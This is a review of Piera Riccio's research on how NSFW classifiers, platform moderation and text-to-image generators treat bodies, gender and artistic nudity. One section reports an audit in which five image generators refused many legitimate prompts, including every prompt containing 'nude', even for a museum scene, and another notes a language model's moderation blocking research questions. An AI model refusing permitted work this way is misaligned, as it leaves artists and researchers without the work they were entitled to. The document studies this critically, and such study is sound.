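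A simpler explanation is that the classifiers may have learned mainly to tell paintings from photographs, since WikiArt consists largely of paintings and the Reddit pictures were pornography. That would not help them classify the censored works, two-thirds of which were photographs or photorealistic drawings. One photographer had told Riccio that platforms tolerate explicit drawings but treat photography as a lesser art, and training classifiers this way could reproduce that double standard.

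CLIP's success also counts against the researchers' conclusion. They call the method "multi-modal" because it combines images and text, but the only text was their own list of labels. CLIP received the same pictures as the other classifiers, with no caption, artist's name or statement of intent. It still did better on art, so the pictures must contain clues that the other classifiers missed.

### Gender and style

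NudeNet flagged 8.3% of the female nudes on WikiArt and 5.5% of the male ones. Private Detector flagged 7.7% and 4.5%. Both differences were statistically significant. OpenNSFW2 made by far the most mistakes, but it flagged female and male nudes at about the same rate.

All three classifiers flagged the same 81 WikiArt nudes, and 11 of these were by one painter, Zinaida Serebriakova, although the collection has only 53 nudes by her. It has 54 by Modigliani, and all three classifiers flagged only three of them. The researchers take this as evidence of bias against certain styles. Serebriakova's number is probably too high to be due to chance, but her subjects or her models' poses could be responsible as well as her style. The contemporary works that all three classifiers flagged tended to show a body near the centre with little else around it.

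Riccio and Oliver (2024) discuss the culture and governance of platforms as well as their technology in *A Techno-Feminist Perspective on the Algorithmic Censorship of Artistic Nudity*, a short article for the Bibliotheca Hertziana, an art history institute. Elsewhere, Riccio summarizes the feminist argument as saying that feminist artists face more censorship than others and that female bodies tend to be more sexualized than male ones. The classifier results modestly support the claim about sexualization, but they don't address the claim about censorship because the researchers did not compare feminist artists with others.

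One artist thought that platforms censored gay couples more than straight ones, and another thought they censored black women more than white women. Many of the artists also had trouble over male nudes.

Some of the unequal treatment comes from the rules themselves. When Tumblr tightened its policy in 2018, it explicitly allowed male nipples and banned female ones. A more accurate classifier would only have enforced that rule more thoroughly. This may be why, as Riccio notes in her thesis, none of the artists explicitly asked for better algorithms. Most of them believed moderation was getting stricter, which suggested to her that they blamed the companies' decisions as well as the software.

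### The platforms' case

Platforms have good reason to be cautious. In 2018 the United States passed FOSTA/SESTA, which made an exception to Section 230, the law that generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. The exception concerns prostitution and sex trafficking, but a company that fears a lawsuit may well remove anything that resembles them. Riccio describes the exception too broadly, as making platforms liable for users' content, and cites research suggesting that the law pushed sex workers into financial insecurity without reducing trafficking.

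The number of uploads is also a problem. Instagram users uploaded an average of 95 million photographs a day in 2021, so a classifier that misjudged one in a thousand would have made 95,000 mistakes a day. Many users are minors, and others object to nudity for religious or cultural reasons.

Consent is an even harder problem, because it is not visible in a picture. Riccio and her co-authors exclude intimate pictures posted without the subject's permission from their study, because they think the problem needs separate research. But a platform has to deal with these pictures and nude art in the same uploads. The pornography that CLIP mistook for art mostly showed women in refined poses and lighting. A moderation system that is lenient towards such pictures would also be lenient towards a flattering nude that a former partner had posted out of spite.

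In *Exposed or Erased*, Riccio and colleagues argue that platforms should treat art as a special case, explain their decisions and offer proper appeals. They also want artists, engineers, policymakers and the public to share in governing moderation. Treating art as a special case requires someone to decide what art is, and scholars disagree about whether a work can be both art and pornography. The art historian among the 14 pointed out that a porn film is also a product of human creativity.

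One of the photographers suggested giving verified credentials to artists who had been to art school, published or exhibited. This would be easy to administer, but emerging artists and those without a museum or gallery behind them would find it hardest to qualify. Don't Delete Art stresses the harm censorship does to these same artists in *THE CAMPAIGN*, a statement of its aims. Credentials also would not prove that the model had agreed to the picture.

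Other artists proposed showing nudity only to users who ask for it. This would address the cultural objection and, if the platform knew its users' ages, much of the concern about minors, but it would not address consent.

Clearer rules would help artists know what they can post, but even permissive rules can be vague. Tumblr has relaxed its policy since 2018 and, as Dazed quotes it, allows "nudity, mature subject matter, or sexual themes" but not "sexually explicit acts". Artists still have to guess whether an erotic drawing is allowed.

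The evidence best supports letting artists appeal to a human reviewer. Appeals cost money, as one of the artists conceded, and expose staff to unpleasant material, but reviewers would need to look only at disputed pictures. The artist could explain the work and show that the model had consented, which no classifier can detect from the image. Artists can appeal only if they know about a restriction, so platforms would have to stop restricting them without notice (shadow-banning).

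## AI-generated images of people and the move to Amsterdam

By 2024, the question Riccio had asked about social media also applied to text-to-image models, which make pictures from written descriptions called prompts. The companies that run these models can reject a prompt or withhold the finished picture before anyone sees it.

Riccio, Curto and Oliver (2024), in *Exploring the Boundaries of Content Moderation in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined the limits that five text-to-image systems place on content. Georgina Curto, of the University of Notre Dame, had also worked on the paper about testing NSFW classifiers. Both papers appeared at workshops in Milan on the same day.

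### What image generators refused in 2024

Riccio and her co-authors looked for requests that image generators blocked without an obvious reason, whereas most safety research on these systems had looked for harmful pictures that the filters missed. They wrote 161 prompts, mostly for realistic portraits of people who might face stigma because of their appearance, health, work, income, religion or politics. Thirty of the prompts concerned nudity in art.

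In July 2024 they gave each prompt to three systems from Stability AI (Stable Image Ultra, Stable Image Core and Stable Diffusion 3), to Midjourney, and to OpenAI's DALL-E 3, which they used through Microsoft's Bing Image Creator. The systems moderated about 24% of the 805 attempts. Most often they rejected the prompt outright, and sometimes they made a picture and then withheld it. Bing also showed black screens or blurred pictures, asked for a more specific prompt, or delivered fewer than the usual four images. The researchers counted missing images as moderation, although images could be missing for other reasons. DALL-E 3 moderated the most prompts and Midjourney the fewest.

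| Person requested | Systems that moderated the request (of five) |
|---|---|
| Online sex worker | 5 |
| Person with anorexia | 4 |
| Breastfeeding baby | 4 |
| Pole dancer | 4 |
| Victim of sexual abuse | 3 |
| Non-monogamous person | 3 |
| Person with severe acne | 2 |
| Obese person | 2 |
| Mafia boss, assassin or smuggler | 0 |

Riccio and colleagues see gender bias in how differently the filters treated the pole dancer and the mafia boss, since dancing is legal and organised crime is not. But a portrait of a mafia boss may show only a man in a suit. The difference shows that the filters were much more sensitive to sex than to crime, which may affect women more even if no rule mentions gender.

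Every system rejected every prompt that contained the word "nude" or a related word, even one describing visitors looking at a sculpture in a museum. The software seems to have reacted to keywords regardless of context.

The companies' written rules did not reliably match what their systems moderated. Midjourney banned even non-explicit nudity, yet it moderated the fewest prompts overall. Only OpenAI's rules restricted images about health, but Stable Diffusion 3 blocked more of the health prompts than OpenAI's DALL-E 3 did. All the companies banned "shocking" content, a term vague enough to cover almost anything.

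OpenAI's rules also restricted politics. DALL-E 3 interfered with 12 of the 13 political prompts, including "an environmentalist president"; the exception was "a communist dictator". The researchers call this consistent with OpenAI's rules. However, they were using a service run by Microsoft, whose own rules did not mention politics, so this may be another case where practice differed from the rules.

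They suggest that American Puritanism influenced the companies' idea of safety. The audit cannot test this, because it included no systems from other cultures for comparison, and Stability AI, which made three of the five systems, is based in London. Fear of bad publicity might also lead a company to block many of the same pictures.

It is also unclear which refusals were mistakes. Riccio and her co-authors argue that leaving out sick or fat people makes them less visible in society. But a system asked to draw "a person with syphilis" has to invent a visible sign of an illness that often has none, and the researchers acknowledge that such pictures could increase stigma. They tried each prompt only once per system, so some results may have been due to chance. The figures describe those systems in July 2024, and companies can change their filters at any time.

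### ImageSet2Text

The audit dealt with pictures that people could not make. Riccio also wanted to study the ones they did make, which required finding patterns in tens of thousands of images. Captioning software usually described one picture at a time, or at most about 30 together. With Galati, Garcia, Oliver and Kajetan Schweighofer of Johannes Kepler University Linz, she developed ImageSet2Text, which writes a single description of hundreds or thousands of pictures. ELLIS Alicante lists the paper in the proceedings of AAAI 2026, a leading AI conference.

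The program collects short facts about a set of pictures. Each fact has a subject, a property and a value. The program starts with three open questions about the pictures' content, background and style. It generates tentative answers from a small sample, then checks them on the whole set.

Suppose the program has already established that a set of 1,000 pictures shows deserts. It picks ten at random. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model that also processes images, writes a question about the desert's colours and answers it for each picture. It then condenses the ten answers into one guess, that the desert is golden yellow. The ten pictures may not be typical, so the program also prepares a more cautious guess, "warm color". It finds this term above "golden yellow" in WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to specific.

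The program checks the general guess first. An open version of CLIP, the model Riccio had used to distinguish art from pornography, compares each of the 1,000 pictures with phrases that support the guess and phrases that contradict it. For "warm color", the supporting phrases include particular warm colours, and the contradicting ones are alternatives at the same level, such as cool colours. A picture supports the guess if the phrase that matches it best is a supporting one. The program keeps the guess if

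supporting pictures / all pictures ≥ 0.8.

If 930 pictures supported "warm color" but only 640 supported "golden yellow", the program would record that the deserts have warm colours and drop the more specific claim. It would then add follow-up questions, for example about brightness, and start another round with a new sample.

A round fails if no guess survives, if the result adds nothing new, or if the language model rejects the question as invalid or unsafe. The program stops after five failed rounds in a row or when it runs out of questions. The language model then turns the recorded facts into a paragraph.

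To test ImageSet2Text's accuracy, Riccio and colleagues assembled 221 sets of 50 to 4,112 pictures. The pictures in each set shared either a caption or an artist, genre and style. The researchers shortened each description to a caption and had a language model judge it against the correct one. ImageSet2Text scored 0.345 out of 1 on the captioned pictures and 0.248 on the art. OpenAI's GPT-4V scored highest among the existing models, with 0.302 and 0.208. On the captioned pictures, GPT-4V got its score from one randomly chosen image per set, so seeing the whole set helped only a little there. GPT-4V beat ImageSet2Text on some of the measures that count matching words.

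The researchers tested completeness on 150 pairs of image sets, where the task was to identify what distinguished one set from the other. An existing program, VisDiff, got this right with its first answer for 61% of the hardest pairs, and for 66% when the researchers gave it the facts collected by ImageSet2Text. On the easy and medium pairs, the gain was two percentage points. These gains are small. If a third of the pairs were hard, the largest gain amounts to two or three pairs.

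In the user study, 198 people rated descriptions of 60 sets of pictures on a scale from 1 to 5. The average ratings were 4.29 for clarity, 4.06 for detail, 3.96 for flow and 3.76 for accuracy. The descriptions did far better than the control texts, but the researchers had made those bad on purpose, for instance by describing dogs when the pictures showed cars. Each participant saw only 16 pictures from a set, too few to judge whether a description fitted all of it.

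One proposed use is to describe photo collections to people who cannot see them. The team consulted Fundación ONCE, a Spanish organisation that works on accessibility. Riccio, Oliver and L. Domene Garcia wrote a paper about this use for a workshop in Honolulu in 2025. The user study offers little evidence for this use because the researchers excluded people with visual impairments. Someone who cannot see the pictures has no easy way to notice a mistake, so accuracy, which received the lowest of the four ratings, matters most here.

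### What people made with the generators

Riccio applied the method to two public collections of generated images. DiffusionDB, from 2022, contains pictures that early users made with Stable Diffusion. Civiverse, from 2024, comes from CivitAI, a site where more experienced users share pictures and models. She searched the prompts for words that refer to people and to artistic styles, then used a person detector to remove pictures without anyone in them. This left 44,428 images in 38 sets from DiffusionDB and 92,426 images in 54 sets from Civiverse, with one style per set.

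She read the descriptions with a list of questions from art history about form, pose and style, and compared her answers with the pictures. The DiffusionDB descriptions often mentioned fantasy, dreams and imagination, and even the people in the "photorealistic" set were called "humanoids". Riccio concludes that people used the model to go beyond reality, but her selection probably exaggerated this, because the search words for people included "robot", "android", "zombie", "vampire" and "wizard".

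She also found that women appeared more often than men, usually with soft and gentle expressions. In Civiverse, many sets showed idealized or heavily sexualized women, whatever style the prompts named. Riccio thinks this shows that users' imagination narrowed within a few years, mostly towards heterosexual male fantasies. But the two collections come from different communities, so the contrast between them may have little to do with time.

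When pictures in Civiverse were explicit, GPT-4o-mini's moderation often blocked ImageSet2Text's questions, and the program stopped early and produced a vague description. It described one explicit set as "digital illustrations featuring a woman characterized by a kind appearance". ImageSet2Text could show that women recurred across styles, but it missed much of how the pictures presented them. The evidence for sexualization therefore comes mainly from Riccio's inspection of the pictures and from the NSFW labels already in the data.

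The descriptions rarely named the style given in the prompts. Riccio's percentages imply that they named a style for 13 of the 38 DiffusionDB sets, five of them correctly, and for nine of the 54 Civiverse sets, two of them correctly. For historical paintings, they named a style in 60% of cases, and about three-quarters of those were correct. Either the generators blurred the styles or the program could not recognize them in digital images.

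### Defaults and choices

Studies of occupations seem to find the opposite imbalance, with too many men. In *HumanCentric-Scenes-AI* (2026), Midjourney drew a man for 73.9% of prompts that described workers without giving a gender. The share was 82.1% when the prompt named the job and 65.7% when it described the role. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports a smaller overall imbalance, with men in 61% of 965 images, but the share was 93% for stereotypically male jobs and 22.5% for stereotypically female ones.

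These results are compatible with Riccio's. The occupation studies measure a model's output when the prompt doesn't specify gender, while her collections also reflect what users asked for. A model can depict most professors as men and still produce mainly images of women on a site where users often request them. Riccio did not separate the model's influence from the users', although both collections include the prompts, which would make this possible.

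The defaults also vary between models. In *The Digital Mirror* (2025), DALL·E 3 depicted 98% of both professors and students as men. Ideogram, another image generator, was much more balanced overall but still showed men more often in the higher-ranking role, with men making up 70% of professors and women 55% of students.

There is less evidence on beauty. In *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet* (2025), participants generally judged the people in generated images to be young. In an exploratory comparison, women generated from neutral prompts had the lightest skin, which resembles Riccio's findings on beauty filters. Participants also rated images from negatively worded prompts as more NSFW. This suggests another explanation for some refusals in the 2024 audit. When a system withheld its picture of an obese person, its content filter may have reacted to nudity that the model had added.

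### Three relations with technology

Riccio's thesis connects filters, moderation and generators through the work of Don Ihde, an American philosopher who described several ways in which people relate to technology. In an embodiment relation, the technology becomes almost part of the body, as glasses do:

(I – technology) → world.

Riccio places beauty filters here, because people present themselves through the filter and want it to go unnoticed.

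In a hermeneutic relation, a person learns about the world by reading an instrument, such as a thermometer:

I → (technology – world).

Riccio includes moderation here because the software scores a picture for obscenity. It fits less well because people usually choose to consult a thermometer, whereas artists do not choose the classifier and rarely see its score. Riccio acknowledges that platforms impose these readings on users.

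In an alterity relation, a person deals with the technology itself as a "quasi-other", something that responds a little like another being but remains a human product:

I → technology –(– world).

This is her category for image generators, which answer a prompt with something the user did not fully foresee.

Riccio admits that the three relations overlap. A filter becomes something to interpret when people judge their bare face against the filtered one. Moderation becomes a quasi-other when artists have to guess how it will behave, and a generator can become an extension of the body for an artist who knows it well. She treats the relations as ways of emphasizing different parts of an experience.

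This makes the framework flexible, but hard to prove wrong. It is most useful for describing changes over time, such as when an artist starts by guessing what the moderator will remove and ends up avoiding nudes without thinking about it. The thesis's broader argument, that all three technologies judge bodies and that these judgments are never neutral, depends more on the experiments than on Ihde.

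Riccio had tried out the framework in 2024 in her paper for xCoAx, a conference on computation and the arts. That version also included chatbots and virtual assistants among the quasi-others. It reported her own results on filters and censorship, but its discussion of image generators relied on other people's work. The audit and ImageSet2Text later added her own work on image generators.

### Visual Imaginaries of Gender

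Riccio's work in Amsterdam continues the third part of the thesis. Visual Imaginaries of Gender is a project led by Nanne van Noord, a computer vision researcher who was an external reviewer of the thesis. It starts from the tendency of image generators to draw men when a prompt does not specify gender. In a University of Amsterdam announcement from March 2025, van Noord asked whether the same bias holds in historical scenes. If it does, it should be easier to generate an image of a man in a traditionally female role than one of a woman as a Roman general.

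The project combines technical experiments with historical research and studies of how people perceive the images. Eftychia Stamkou contributes social psychology, and Melvin Wevers contributes history. The University of Amsterdam also lists the Sandberg Instituut, the Amsterdam University of Applied Sciences and the design agency Studio Bertels as partners. Workshops are meant to show how artists use the generators and deal with the biases in them.

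Riccio's exact post at the University of Amsterdam and her start date are not confirmed. The university advertised a two-year contract, *Postdoc on Visual Imaginaries of Gender in Generative AI*, preferably starting from September 2025, the month she defended her thesis. She may well have taken it, but the project's team list does not include her, and her ELLIS member profile gives only the university's name.

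She did speak for the project on 10 March 2026 at SPUI25, a venue for public academic events in Amsterdam. The programme, University of Amsterdam's *Synthetic Genders*, announced four themes for her talk:

- how users give fictional female characters sexual and emotional meanings
- how generators reproduce and amplify the treatment of gender in historical art styles
- how AI portraits that "enhance" people's appearance continue the practice of beauty filters
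- how abusive pictures of women circulate on social media, and how to prevent gender-based violence while protecting free expression

The last theme comes close to the problem of intimate pictures posted without consent, which her work on censorship had set aside.

### Fruit dramas

Riccio's next paper from Amsterdam, *I Was Scrolling and Then I Saw a Pregnant Strawberry* (2026), studied "fruit dramas", short AI-generated soap operas about cartoon fruit that had spread across social media. In the one that caught her attention, a strawberry called Strawberrina gives birth to an eggplant, and her husband realizes that she has had an affair with her eggplant boss. The format became so widespread that the Italian right-wing party Lega published one on TikTok.

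From mid-March to late April 2026, Riccio saved all 137 such videos that appeared in her Instagram feed, from 61 accounts, and annotated them by hand. A main female character was portrayed negatively in 73.7% of them, and a main male character in 33.6%. The women cheated, chased money or abandoned their children, while the men were typically loyal husbands. Pregnancy featured in 43 videos, and in 28 of these the baby's appearance revealed an affair.

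Riccio compares this plot to old fears about racial mixing. The comparison is strongest for a video about a brown strawberry who has painted himself red all his life. His secret comes out when his wife has twins, one red and one brown, and the couple then mistreat the brown one.

She calls the effect of the cute style "aesthetic laundering", meaning that round bodies and pastel colours make assault, forced pregnancy and child abuse seem harmless. She argues that this also gets the videos past moderation, but the paper does not test the claim. Some videos and accounts disappeared while she was still annotating, and the platform may have removed them.

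Riccio acknowledges that Instagram's recommendations shaped her sample. She was also the only annotator, and she had no comparison group of soap operas made by people. The figures therefore show a strong pattern in the videos she saw, but not whether AI made the stories more sexist or only made sexist stories cheaper to produce.
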